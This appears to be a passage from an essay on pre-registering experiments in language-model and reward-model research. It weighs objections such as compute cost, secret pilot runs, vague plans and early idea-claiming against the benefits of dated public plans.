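Hofman and colleagues suggested saving the forms in a code repository as a simple alternative to a registry. Dates in a repository usually come from the author's own computer, so they are weaker evidence than a registry's record. A repository works best if it is public from the start, because other people can then keep copies. None of these methods can stop someone who controls the code and is determined to cheat, but they prevent honest mistakes and make later changes visible.

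### Objections and replies

Søgaard and colleagues present the case for and against pre-registration in language research as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One worry is that it would push researchers towards safe, predictable hypotheses. Many useful studies start with curiosity about a model and produce findings that the researchers could not have listed in advance. The reply is that researchers don't need to register exploratory work as long as they label it as exploratory, and that they can relabel a registered study if it changes direction. Malik and colleagues, for example, learned from their results that a mismatch between reward model and policy can ruin training, which another team could now register as a prediction.

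A stronger objection is that the plan takes too much compute. If each of the 70 runs in the model registration needed 16 GPUs for two days, as in the experiments by Malik and colleagues, the plan would take 2,240 GPU-days. But most of that compute goes to repeat runs, which a sound comparison needs even without a registered plan. A team that can run only three seeds can still register its baseline, and readers will know that the test was weak.

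Some researchers argue the opposite, that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and report one. She gives a similar answer to those who think sharing code is enough. Shared code lets others repeat the final experiment, but it doesn't reveal the versions the researchers abandoned. When an experiment requires 70 expensive training runs, few outsiders could repeat even the final version.

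Researchers can also run secret pilots and register only the comparison that worked. The sceptic in the dialogue notes that registering before data collection would prevent this, but because most language research reuses existing data, it would allow only one registered study per dataset. Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This relies on honesty, although making a false statement in a public record is riskier than staying silent.

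Reward-model researchers can partly guard against the effects of a secret pilot by registering the baseline and then retraining everything with new seeds. Lucky training runs from the pilot then can't contribute to the reported score, and the pilot can't show which new runs will be lucky. The team can still use the pilot to choose a weak baseline or favourable questions, so the rule for drawing the pool and the choice of benchmarks need a justification that does not depend on it.

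A vague plan barely restricts the choice of baseline. For example, "We will compare with the best reward model" would permit any of the rules in this section's first table for naming the best. The sceptic in the dialogue adds that registration loses its value if researchers list too many hypotheses or keep updating the plan. Researchers can check a plan by giving it to two colleagues with a made-up table of results and asking each to name the baseline. If the colleagues name different reward models, the plan is too vague.

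Public plans may also encourage researchers to claim an idea early and discourage others from working on it. Registries reduce this problem by letting authors keep a dated plan private until publication. But as Søgaard and colleagues note, two groups may then do the same study without knowing it.

They conclude that language researchers should pre-register only confirmatory work where a false result could do serious harm, as in legal or medical applications. But much of the delay and effort they describe comes from their assumption that reviewers must approve each plan before work begins. A dated one-page plan that nobody reviews avoids most of that delay and effort, and is reasonable to ask of any paper whose main claim is a win over the best reward model.

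It is harder to tell whether registration makes results more accurate. According to Vaccaro, pre-registered studies, mostly in psychology, tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Registration may be the cause, but Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers who choose to register may already be more careful.
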